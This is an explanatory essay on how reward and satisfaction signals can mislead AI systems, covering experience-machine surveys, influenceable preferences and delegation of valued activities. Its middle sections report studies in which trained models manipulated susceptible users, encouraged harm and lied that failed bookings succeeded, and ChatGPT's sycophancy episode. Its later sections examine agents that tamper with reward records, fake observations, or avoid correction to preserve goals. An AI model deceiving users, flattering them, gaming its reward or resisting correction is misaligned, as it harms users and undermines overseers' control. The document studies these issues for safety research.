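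Hedonists have offered several explanations for why people refuse to enter the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of the people who refused in one study had ignored the terms of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others cited responsibilities to their families, which is a moral reason to stay outside and doesn't show that life inside would be worse for them. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for contact with reality. His claim is hard to test, because people who refuse are turning down the more pleasant life, and he has to explain their choice by a hidden desire for pleasure.

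### How many people would plug in

The explanation researchers have tested most is status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked students to imagine learning that they had lived their whole lives inside a machine, and to say whether they wanted to leave. He told some students nothing about their real lives, and told others that they were prisoners or rich artists outside the machine.

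The philosopher Dan Weijers asked people to choose between life in a machine and real life for a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in the machine without knowing it, and had nearly all his best experiences there. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) describes this survey and another that changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

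| The choice | Researcher | People asked | Chose the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enter the machine, in Nozick's wording | Weijers | 79 | 16% |
| Stay in it, knowing nothing about life outside | De Brigard | 24 | 46% |
| Stay in it, or wake up in a maximum security prison | De Brigard | 24 | 87% |
| Stay in it, or wake up as a millionaire artist in Monaco | De Brigard | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, who has been far happier in the machine | Weijers | 82 | 55% |
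| Boris, who will be equally happy either way | Rowland | 81 | 10% |

De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. The prison version only weakly supports this, because it mostly shows that people don't want to be in prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the prison figure, which makes the effect of reversing the question look larger than it was. The other two versions give his conclusion some support, since only about half the students wanted to leave the machine, whereas 84% of Weijers's subjects refused to enter it. But De Brigard asked just 24 students per version, and leaving would also have meant losing everyone they knew.

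The share of participants who chose the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's wording and the first Boris story. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) attributes 12 of those points to removing the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing irrelevant details. So attachment to the status quo explains part of the reluctance, probably less than half.

In Rowland's survey, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris when both lives would be equally happy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the survey badly flawed because it didn't let people say that the two lives were equally good, which is the hedonist's answer. But Rowland had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. The survey is therefore decent evidence that people care about reality, but it can't show how much they care, because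 choosing reality didn't require Boris to give up any happiness.

People's apparent attachment to reality may partly be attachment to other people. In a newer survey by Weijers, 42% of 140 people said they would enter a machine that offered much more enjoyable experiences. When Weijers told another group of 101 that their friends and family had already entered machines of their own, 68% said they would enter.

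### What follows for a satisfaction maximiser

If pleasure is the only good, an AI that kept its users in lasting and genuine pleasure would not have failed them, whatever it did to their brains. It could still fail by mistaking a smile or a high rating for pleasure, or by creating a craving without enjoyment, as may have happened to the rats at the lever. Flattery that leads someone into a ruinous decision takes away more pleasure later than it gives now. A hedonist who cares about everybody's pleasure also has a reason to keep people out of the tank, since people inside it can't help anyone else.

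If pleasure is not the only good, satisfaction is only a proxy for what is good for the user, even when the designers measure it perfectly. The reward would have to depend on facts outside the user's head, such as whether the praise was honest. A better brain scan would not help, because the deceived artist really is as happy as the scan shows. Adding up good moments would not be enough either. Nozick points out that most of us would choose a life of growing happiness over one of declining happiness, even if the totals were equal.

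On another view, people are better off when they get what they want. Most people would then be worse off in the machine, because they want to live in the real world, while the minority who want to plug in would be better off. Designers can see a problem with forcing the machine on everyone without deciding between these theories, since even in Weijers's newer survey, 58% refused it when their friends and family were still outside. But what people want is a good guide only if the wants themselves are good, and an AI may be able to change them.

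### Which preferences should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

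Carroll and colleagues replace the user's fixed reward function with one that can change, written R_θ. Here θ stands for everything in the person's mind that affects how they judge an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each of the AI's actions can change both the state of the world and θ. The designers therefore have to decide which θ to use to evaluate those actions, and Carroll and colleagues show what goes wrong with the obvious choices.

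One possible objective scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. Suppose an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob scores the first theory at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then scores each later one at +100. The AI's total is back to zero after the second theory and positive after the third, so over three or more steps its best policy is to convert him and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues think recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time have an objective close to this one.

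Judging everything by Bob's final preferences is worse. His original dislike of conspiracy theories no longer counts at all, so the AI gains by converting him even if it acts only once. The usual training from human feedback resembles this objective, in their view, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Judging by Bob's initial preferences seems safer in one respect, because the AI gains nothing from pleasing a changed Bob, but it can also trap him in those preferences. If he already believes in conspiracies when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him believing in them and draw him back if he starts to have doubts. Initial preferences can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had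 it. An AI acting on that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

More cautious objectives make an AI much less useful. The designers could score outcomes by how the person would have judged them if the AI had never acted, but then a tutor or a therapy chatbot would get no credit for improving anyone's judgement. They could also let the AI act only if every version of the person it could bring about would prefer the result to its doing nothing, but no action meets that condition in Bob's case.

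Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either permits influence that people may not want or risks being too cautious to be useful. We can't choose among them by mathematics alone, because the same numbers can describe both welcome and unwelcome influence. For example, if Bob dreaded exercise until he took it up and then loved it, we might be glad that the AI had persuaded him. The comparison doesn't prove that no good objective exists, and Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful because people often help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

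### Models that learn to please susceptible users

Language models have learned behaviour in training similar to that in the imaginary example of Bob and Alice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. After each round of conversations, training made replies like those with a thumbs-up more likely and replies like those with a thumbs-down less likely.

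The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the conversations, but within a few rounds it was learning to do harm. It encouraged users who talked about wanting to take drugs or steal, and it agreed with users who asked political questions, however extreme their views. When users asked it to book a trip and the booking tool failed without their seeing it, the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to put them off the trip, which would make the missing ticket unimportant to them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

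Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy conversations again with only 2% of users susceptible. The model received a short description of each user, in which the susceptible users came across as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give everyone else proper advice. It could get the highest reward only by treating the two groups differently.

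This bears on Loosemore's objection. The model could evidently tell good advice from bad, since it gave good advice to 98% of users, but it still harmed the rest. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason in a private scratchpad, it nearly always justified the harmful replies as for the user's own good.

The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried worked only in part. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the total, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies about tickets, but the trained model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which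 is harder to spot.

The study's weakness is that it used simulated users, and the experimenters decided what would please them. It shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how much of it real users give. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned the same behaviour. When the team rewarded the model over longer conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not clearly increase, so the experiment provides little evidence about slow manipulation over weeks or months.

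### Flattery in ChatGPT

Real users encountered a milder version of this problem in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

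OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), noted that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models, and that this update had focused too much on short-term feedback. That fits what Williams and colleagues found in simulation, but it does not show that the model had learned to pick out susceptible users or that ratings were the only cause.

OpenAI planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that this would help with some kinds of influence but not others. Misleading headlines get clicks today but reduce trust later, so a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid them. However, such a system can also benefit from slow changes in what people want. Converting Bob, for example, only increases reward from the third step onwards, and Alice's assistant would score very well on long-term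 satisfaction.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined Claude conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, their value judgements or their actions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than they did in general when the potential for any of these distortions was moderate or severe. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would risk rewarding behaviour that may be bad for users.

The pattern changed in conversations where the distortion seemed to have actually happened. Users' ratings were well below the usual level when it affected their value judgements or actions, but still above that level when it affected their picture of reality. One possible reason is that people can come to regret something they did, whereas someone who has accepted a false belief doesn't know that anything is wrong. The data can't confirm this, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody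 knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. If the explanation is right, thumbs-down ratings will reveal some of the harm that users notice but not the false beliefs that please them.

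## Activities people value for their own sake

Whether an AI system helps someone by finishing a task depends on why she was doing it herself. If she is doing a crossword for enjoyment, an assistant that fills it in spoils her evening, even if it tells her at once what it has done. Greater competence would not help, because the assistant would just fill in the grid faster. An AI system can therefore fail its user without flattering her, misleading her or changing what she wants.

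### Taxes, homework and crosswords

A person may do a task only to get the result, to gain something else by doing it, or because doing it is what she wants. The outcome is different in each case if an AI does the whole task well:

| Why she does it | Example | What she has if an AI does it all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only for the result | Filing a tax return | What she wanted, and a free afternoon |
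| For something she gains by doing it, such as skill | Homework | Correct answers, but not the skill |
| For the activity itself | A crossword, a climb, cooking for friends | A result without the activity she wanted |

An activity shortcut can spoil homework or a crossword, but not a tax return, because the user loses nothing she valued when software files it correctly. Cooking for friends is a mixed case. The guests have to eat, so a host who has burnt the main course may be glad of a delivery. But if an AI orders an excellent dinner before she starts cooking, the guests are fed and she loses the chance to cook for them.

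People can gain motivation as well as skill by doing a task themselves. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) examined personal goals that an AI had written for people and found that delegating the writing undermined the motivation goals are meant to provide. This matters because even a well-worded goal achieves nothing until someone acts on it. According to the paper, the same problem is likely in therapy, educational planning and reflective writing.

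The same person can value an activity for its own sake in one setting and only for its result in another. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), researchers interviewed students on introductory programming courses. Some enjoyed programming because the effort made the result feel earned. One wrote games in Java "just for fun" but did the coursework only to "get the grade". An AI that wrote all of this student's code would take away the fun of writing games. It would also get the student the grade they wanted, though the coursework was meant to teach programming.

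People seem to take this kind of loss into account when they decide what to delegate. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about nine tasks each, drawn from 45 that an AI agent might do for them, from booking travel to managing money. People wanted less automation where they worried that it would reduce their personal fulfilment, but worries about privacy made no difference once the researchers had allowed for other factors. In their own words, many said that the AI could do much of the work as long as they stayed involved or made the final decision. The situations were imagined, so the answers don't show what these people would do in practice.

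### Choosing the harder way

People can want the work as well as the result, though this may seem odd. The philosopher Bernard Suits based his definition of a game on this preference. He summarised playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In a passage quoted in The Marginalian (2026), he wrote that introducing such obstacles outside games would seem "decidedly irrational".

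The full definition has three parts, which Thomas Hurka explains in Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, a pair of papers on why games are worth playing:

- **A goal that anyone could describe without mentioning the game.** In golf, it is that a ball enters a hole. Suits calls this the prelusory goal.
- **Rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it.** Golfers may not carry the ball to the hole, and mountaineers may not take a helicopter to the summit.
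- **A willingness to accept those rules because they make the activity possible.** A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is not playing a game. He would use the machine if he had one.

The goal of a crossword is a grid with the right letters in it. Newspapers often print the solution a few pages away, and solvers choose not to copy it. An AI system that looks for the most efficient way to finish the grid would treat that choice as a mistake to correct. It would be wrong about the solver, even though the same reasoning would be right for a farmer who also works slowly towards a result that a machine could deliver at once.

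In *Games and the art of agency*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen builds on this definition and separates two reasons for playing. In achievement play, the player wants to win, either for its own sake or for something winning brings, such as money. In striving play, the player takes on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Marathon runners don't take a taxi to the finish line, and basketball players don't come back after hours with a ladder to drop balls through the hoop. Nguyen calls the goals of striving play disposable ends, because players care about them intensely during the game and lose interest when it is over.

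Nguyen describes playing racquetball with his wife, in games that are exciting because the two are evenly matched. If a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he could reasonably refuse, because the lessons would make the games one-sided. Someone who wanted only to win would accept. Nguyen tries as hard as he can to win during a game, so an observer who watched only the games could not tell whether he wanted only to win.

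Nguyen doesn't think Suits's definition covers every game, since some are make-believe with no obstacles. The definition also doesn't cover every activity that people value for its own sake. It fits the crossword and the climb well, but a cook who wants to make a meal for her friends herself doesn't have to want it to be hard, and may happily use the best oven she can find.

### What the difficulty is worth

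The philosopher Gwen Bradford's account of achievement offers a reason to value doing something the hard way. As Bradford (2016) summarises it in *Featured Philosop-her*, an achievement is a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The product need not be valuable, since standing on top of Everest does nobody any good. But the process must be difficult, so someone who reaches the summit by helicopter has achieved very little. Tying a shoelace is usually not an achievement, but it is for a man with only one arm.

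Bradford thinks achievement is good because it exercises capacities that are central to being human. Difficult activity exercises the will, and doing it competently exercises reason. An obvious objection is that this view would make it worthwhile to wash all one's clothes by hand. Bradford accepts that washing clothes by hand has some value, and points out that people bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better. But people still have reason not to spend every day doing laundry this way, because other achievements deserve the time more.

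Hurka illustrates a similar idea with numbers. In his scheme, each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for each other goal achieved as a means to it. Someone who achieves seven unrelated goals gets 7 units. If the seven goals instead form a pyramid, with four small goals serving two larger ones, which serve one at the top, the small goals are worth 1 each, the middle ones 3 each and the top one 7, for a total of 17. If the same person reached the top goal with no steps in between, it might be worth just 1.

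The numbers are only an illustration of how the same result can have very different value depending on how someone reached it. Hurka thinks games are the clearest example, because their goals are trivial and so their value must come from "process rather than product, journey rather than destination".

Hurka also thinks results matter. Someone who fails at the last step through bad luck has achieved less than someone who succeeds. An activity with a good result, such as curing a patient, is also better in itself than an equally difficult game. By this account, the woman loses something on evenings when she gets stuck and doesn't finish, so an assistant that refused all help would not serve her well either.

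Other philosophers disagree about what makes these activities valuable. Nguyen objects that a game's rules may create difficulty for the sake of the experience it produces, such as the feeling that one's abilities are just enough for the problem. On this view, easier games can also be worth playing. Tasioulas, in his reply to Hurka, argues that play matters more than achievement. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) argues that accounts based on difficulty focus too much on the will, and that an achievement can exercise other human capacities instead.

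On any of these views, the filled grid gives the woman almost nothing. The views differ more about hints. If difficulty counts, each hint makes the puzzle less of an achievement, even if she types every letter. If the fit between puzzle and ability counts, a good hint can improve the evening by making a hopeless clue solvable. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by rewarding the assistant for difficulty, because that would reward it for withholding help she would welcome.

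### Evidence that people care how things come about

Economists have studied a related idea outside games. In *Introducing Procedural Utility*, Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003) use the term procedural utility for the well-being people get from how a result comes about, in addition to the result itself. They trace it to people's psychological needs to direct their own actions, feel competent, and feel connected to and respected by others.

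They review evidence from several areas of life:

- **Work.** In British, German and Swiss data, self-employed people were more satisfied with their jobs than employees, even after the researchers allowed for pay, working hours and other differences.
- **Politics.** A survey of more than 6,000 residents of Switzerland compared regions with stronger and weaker rights to vote on laws directly. Citizens and foreigners were both more satisfied with their lives where those rights were stronger. The effect was about three times as large for citizens, who could use the rights, as for foreigners, who lived with the results but could not vote.
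- **Law.** People in court-ordered arbitration were much more likely to accept the award if they thought the process was fair, and fairness mattered more than how well they had done.

The evidence shows that people can value the same result differently depending on how it came about, but it has limits. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can hold the results of self-employment and employment perfectly equal. Most of the evidence also concerns how institutions treat people, such as whether a judge hears them, rather than activities like solving a crossword. *Beyond outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2005) lists activities that people value intrinsically as a separate source of procedural utility, and solving a crossword belongs in that category. Both sources involve the need to feel competent and to act for oneself, which handing someone a completed crossword also frustrates.

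Frey and colleagues accept that procedural utility is an outcome if "outcome" covers everything people value, but economic models usually define outcomes much more narrowly, often as money. AI designers also have to choose a definition. They could include the woman solving the puzzle in the outcome of the evening, but this won't affect the assistant if its reward depends only on the grid.

### Is the activity only a means to enjoyment?

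A hedonist might object that this overstates the importance of the activity. On this view, if a woman does the crossword because she enjoys it, enjoyment is the result she wants, and solving is a means to it, much as filling in a form is a means to a tax refund.

Even if this is right, an AI that fills in the grid still fails the user, because it removes the means without providing the enjoyment. An activity can be a means to something and still be impossible to delegate. For instance, Nguyen took up racquetball partly for his health, which someone else's running would not improve. To tell whether an AI can safely take over an activity, it helps to ask whether the person would still get what she wants from it if she took no part. She would still get her tax refund if an AI filed the return, but she would miss the pleasure of working out a crossword clue if it gave her the answer.

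The enjoyment is also hard to separate from the effort to reach the goal. Nguyen argues that players have to pursue winning wholeheartedly, as if it were what they finally wanted, to have the experience they came for. If they kept in mind that they were only playing for fun, they would have a reason to put off winning to prolong the fun. Nguyen describes a friend's ten-year-old son who was beating his father at Monopoly. Whenever the father was about to lose, the boy gave him money so that the boy could bankrupt him again. An assistant rewarded for the woman's enjoyment might similarly keep her from ever quite finishing, and she would soon see that there was no point in trying.

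The hedonist's objection does matter if a system can produce the enjoyment without the activity, as in Nozick's experience machine. A hedonist would then have no reason to miss the crossword, but Hurka would, because he thinks achieving goals in the real world is good apart from any pleasure it brings. His evidence is that people admire great athletes and chess players for their skill. A hedonist could reply that people admire skill because it delights them. Designers don't need to settle this dispute to see what is wrong with filling in the crossword for the user.

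### A reward that depends only on the grid

The crossword example shows why a reward may not be able to represent what the woman wants. Suppose again, using invented numbers, that she finishes 80% of her puzzles when given hints, and that she finds 85% of the answers herself, since even an unfinished grid contains many answers she worked out. She finds none if the assistant fills in the grid, and none if it alters the record, assuming the app then closes the puzzle.

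| What the assistant does | Reward for completion | Value measured by the answers she finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives hints | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Fills in the grid | 1 | 0 |
| Alters the record | 1 | 0 |

Completion again favours the two worthless policies. Suppose the designers now make the record impossible to alter and give the assistant a reward based on the grid itself. Let *a* be the reward for a finished grid and *b* the reward for an unfinished one, with *a* at least as large as *b*. On average the assistant earns

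with hints: 0.8*a* + 0.2*b*

by filling in the grid: *a*

The average with hints can't be larger than *a*, whatever numbers the designers choose. If they made *b* larger than *a* to discourage shortcuts, the assistant would do best by preventing her from ever finishing.

Partial credit for half-finished grids doesn't help either. At least one grid earns the highest possible reward, and the assistant can write that grid itself every evening. Giving hints leads to different grids on different evenings, and their average reward can't exceed that maximum. So no reward that depends only on the final grid can make giving hints better than every shortcut.

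This fault differs from choosing the wrong numbers because it can occur even if the designers know that she wants to solve the puzzle herself. The puzzle can end up with the same letters in the same squares whether she or the assistant solves it, and an end-state reward must then give both evenings the same score. A history-based reward could score them differently because it depends on the whole sequence of actions and observations.

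The argument shows only that the filled grid scores at least as high as any alternative, so a better policy may tie with it. For example, the assistant could give hints all evening and fill in whatever is left when she goes to bed. Every puzzle would then be finished, and she would still find 85% of the answers. The completion reward is 1 in both cases, so it gives the assistant no reason to prefer either policy.

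Many training methods break such a tie by giving less weight to later rewards. If each minute of delay makes a reward worth 1% less, a reward that arrives after an hour is worth about 55% as much as an immediate one. Filling in the grid immediately then earns the assistant almost twice as much discounted reward as waiting for her to finish.

### When a simple measure takes over

People can also come to treat a finished grid as what matters. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes two friends of a relative, John and Shelley, who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. On a long European holiday, they refused to go to the opera because it would not give them enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goal. Nguyen calls this value capture, which happens when a person's surroundings offer a simplified version of her values and "the simplified version takes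 over" (Nguyen, in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, 2026).

In value capture, a person who uses a measure stops checking it against her own richer idea of what she values. Someone who wants to feel healthier can avoid this while aiming for more steps. After a few months she checks whether she feels better, and she drops the target if she doesn't, so she is still judging it by her own idea of health.

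Nguyen thinks this is harmful because values need to fit the person who has them. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He flourished once he began to look for elegant climbs that he could do with control. Institutions can't adjust a standard measure to suit each person in this way, because they need it to mean the same thing for everyone.

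The philosopher Sven Neth agrees that something is going wrong, but finds it unclear what. A proxy leaves out part of what people value by definition, and it can still help them make decisions. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, therefore asks when maximising a proxy makes things worse. One example has two good things, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), and limited resources:

total value = *x* + *y*, where 2^*x* + 2^*y* can be at most 20

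Suppose that happiness and beauty both start at 3, that neither can fall below zero, and that only happiness is easy to measure. Maximising happiness alone raises it to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to zero, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both had started at 2, the same policy would have raised the total from 4 to about 4.25.

The fall in beauty to its minimum is an instance of a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The theorem assumes that increasing any feature uses up resources and that increasing any measured feature raises the proxy. If an unmeasured feature were above its minimum, someone could raise the proxy by moving resources from that feature to a measured one. The proxy can therefore be at its maximum only when every unmeasured feature is at its minimum.

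Neth adds that this does harm if some unmeasured feature is above its minimum now and every possible situation in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. The condition holds for the woman with the crossword if every evening on which she finds no answers is worse for her than an ordinary evening with hints.

The theorem also explains why filling in the last few answers at bedtime seemed harmless. With one puzzle a night, completion can't go above 1, so the assistant gains nothing by filling in more of the answers for her. If it were rewarded for every puzzle finished and the supply were endless, each minute she spent thinking would reduce its reward, so the highest-scoring policy would leave her no answers to find.

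Neth presents these results as support for Nguyen's worry, but the two explanations cover somewhat different cases. Nguyen's explanation applies to a climber who is unhappy with the standard scale but has stopped asking whether it suits him, even if he never climbs very hard. Neth's depends on how far someone maximises the measure, which makes it easier to apply to an AI trained to maximise a score. However, it describes only the eventual result of maximisation, not how soon the harm begins.

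### What ratings and choices leave out

Designers might hope to avoid these problems by letting the woman judge. They could reward the assistant based on her ratings, or have it learn what she wants from her choices.

Ratings can reflect some of the difference. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) tested AI alerts in a time-pressured task. Some alerts left people to work out part of the meaning. Helpfulness ratings for these alerts stayed steady over the session, while those for a more basic system fell, and people did not find the task more demanding. But people did not welcome every form of participation, and could experience missing information as an obstacle.

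The people in that experiment rated help that they had used while doing a task. A rating for a finished product is less informative because, as *Optimized but Unowned* warns, a tool can produce excellent output while failing to keep people engaged. The woman may rate a completed grid highly because she is pleased it's finished, and she can give a single rating without comparing the evening with the one she would otherwise have had. Frey and colleagues could detect the value of participation only by comparing people who had lived under different procedures.

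A user's choices can also mislead an assistant, because even sincere effort towards a goal doesn't reveal why the person took it up. Someone who watched basketball without knowing about games would see ten people trying desperately to put a ball through a hoop. They would naturally conclude that the players want the ball to go through as often as possible, and that a ladder would help. A runner who refuses a taxi shows that she wants to run, rather than just reach her destination. The most informative choices are therefore often those in which a person turns down an easier way. An assistant that fills in a puzzle grid as soon as it appears never gives the user the chance to refuse.

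Even her explicit requests depend on when she makes them. She may refuse all help at nine o'clock, then ask for the answer at eleven when she is stuck on the last clue. If the app shows how many days in a row she has finished the puzzle, she may ask for the whole grid on a busy evening to keep the count going. The assistant should do as she asks without concluding that she had wanted finished grids all along.

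How the assistant offers help may also affect her choice. *Process Utility and the Effect of Inaction Frames* found that people's preferences between two options could reverse depending on whether they had to act or do nothing to get one of them. She might therefore let the assistant fill in the grid if it would do so unless she objected, even though she would never have asked it to.

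## Defences that protect the reward process

The crossword assistant can alter the record of finished puzzles only if it can reach it, so designers can try to block access by isolating or encrypting the reward process. Everitt and Hutter don't expect such barriers to hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most of them. They look instead for designs under which an agent gains nothing by tampering, however capable it becomes.

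### Judging the future by the present reward

A standard agent maximises whatever number arrives later, so it can gain by changing the rule that will produce that number. Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet this problem, in 2007, while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to make the agent score each imagined future with the reward function it has now. Everitt and Hutter call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. When choosing an action at step k, the two kinds of agent maximise

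standard agent: the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over all later steps t

current-RF agent: the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over all later steps t

The settings of the scoring rule, Θ_k, are already in place when the agent chooses an action, so the action can't change them. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, switching a setting no longer makes the objects in the goal area worth more to the agent, because it still plans by the old setting.

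However, the user may correct the settings later, and the agent will then pursue something else. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out to make room for diamonds. How the agent treats the user depends on whether it takes such changes into account when it plans.

Suppose the agent does predict how a change to its settings would alter its later behaviour. The program starts with the two settings reversed, so the agent predicts that a corrected version of itself would deliver the diamond and leave the rocks, a bad outcome by its present settings. It therefore avoids both the user and the setting tiles, and gathers rocks. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents in general have this kind of reason to preserve their goals. The agent no longer inflates its reward by switching the diamond setting, but it still tampers with feedback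 and protects a reward function that was wrong from the start.

Now suppose the agent plans as if it would follow its present settings forever. The possibility of a correction then doesn't affect its plans, so it has no reason to avoid one. It sets off to collect rocks and passes the user, who stands beside its starting point and corrects its settings. From then on it gathers diamonds. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had already used this way of planning to design agents that don't resist interruption.

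This agent accepts correction but doesn't seek it. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep gathering rocks. It also wouldn't take a longer route to avoid a tile that corrupted its settings. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes this as a risk of self-modification through indifference. According to Everitt and Hutter, the choice between the two versions depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or for the user to be able to change it.

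Both versions need the settings to be private, meaning they affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents could read them, an agent might change its settings to convince the others that it would cooperate. Both also need a reward that depends on the state of the world and not on the settings in force at the time. The version that plans for changes also needs the settings to carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might change them just to learn from the user's reaction. Everitt and Hutter accept that these assumptions will often hold only partly.

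### Treating the reward as an unknown fact

An agent that anticipates correction resists it because it treats its current settings as final. Designers could instead have the agent treat those settings as a guess about what the user wants, but an agent that is still learning its values may interfere with the learning process. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that such an agent already has some values, which affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the process. The remedy is to ensure that the agent can't expect to steer its learning toward what it prefers.

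In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward, R(S_t; Θ*), without knowing Θ*. It treats the user's corrections, choices and instructions as evidence about Θ*, and tampering with that evidence can't change Θ* itself. If the agent knows that the user in the grid is trustworthy, it goes to her as soon as possible, learns that she wants diamonds, and delivers the diamond. If the grid also contained an unreliable source of instructions, the agent would disregard it.

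This defence depends on the agent having correct beliefs about how the evidence relates to what the user wants. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn this relationship from experience, and its designers have to specify it. They might assume that people act roughly rationally to get what they want, but that assumption doesn't describe evidence the agent has corrupted, and it can be wrong about ordinary people too. An agent with a mistaken specification might dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Even with a correct specification, the agent has a reason to get more information, and it might forcefully interrogate the user to get it.

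Counterfactual rewards avoid some of these problems. The designers choose a simple policy that they trust not to manipulate anyone, and the agent predicts what reward function the user would have given it if it had followed that policy. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has explored the grid knows how the user corrects the settings, so it can predict that she would have set diamonds to +1 and rocks to −1. It then gathers diamonds. Avoiding the user doesn't help the agent, because its reward function is the one she would have given it under the safe policy.

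The designers no longer have to specify how evidence relates to the user's wishes, as long as the agent can learn what causes her corrections and those causes work the same way under the safe policy. But the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy. Carroll and colleagues found a similar drawback in judging an AI tutor by the preferences its student would have had without it. Both forms of learning can also take a lot of computation.

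Everitt and Hutter suggest combining the approaches, so that an agent learns what the user wants but ignores the possibility that she will change how it learns. If the learning went wrong, she could replace the learning process with one that always returned the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to stop her.

### When the agent falsifies what it sees

None of this helps if the agent fills its camera's view with fake diamonds, as it could in the second version of the grid.

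In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents called observation-utility maximisers. Such an agent uses its own utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, to evaluate everything it has done and observed. It gains nothing by seizing the reward signal, because it isn't maximising that signal. Since the history includes the agent's actions, the function can in principle assign no value to diamonds that appeared just after the agent stepped on the tile that makes fakes. Everitt and Hutter class this as a history-based reward. It is difficult to write a function that recognises every such trick in a long record of actions and images.

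In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proposes defining utility on the agent's model of its environment instead of on its observations. The agent builds that model from its actions and observations. Suppose it adds a fake diamond to its view, so that the camera shows a diamond in the goal area. The agent can still remove the fake and look again. To predict future observations well, its model must therefore track where the real diamond is. A reward based on this belief doesn't rise until the real diamond reaches the goal area.

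This works only if the observations sometimes reveal the truth. The model learns by predicting observations, and representing a fact that no observation could show would not improve its predictions. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, even though the designers define the function before the agent learns its model. Hibbard suggests describing the relevant objects in advance and matching those descriptions to the model once the agent has learned it. This matching could be difficult with a neural network, whose internal states are hard to interpret.

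The meaning of those states can also shift. For example, a model might represent 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), then represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9) after further training. A reward function that reads the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for such changes, unlike one that ignores them, may therefore have a reason to keep its model as it is, even when further training would improve it.

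### Using the reward as evidence

Dewey's and Hibbard's agents both need a utility function, but Dewey also considered agents that are uncertain which function is right and learn from experience. As *value learners and wireheading* explains, such an agent judges an action by the utility function it will have afterwards, which seems to favour actions that lead to an easily satisfied function. The post argues that wireheading "in the traditional sense" is still impossible because the agent updates its function by an abstract calculation from evidence, not through a physical change to its memory, but an agent can also manufacture the evidence.

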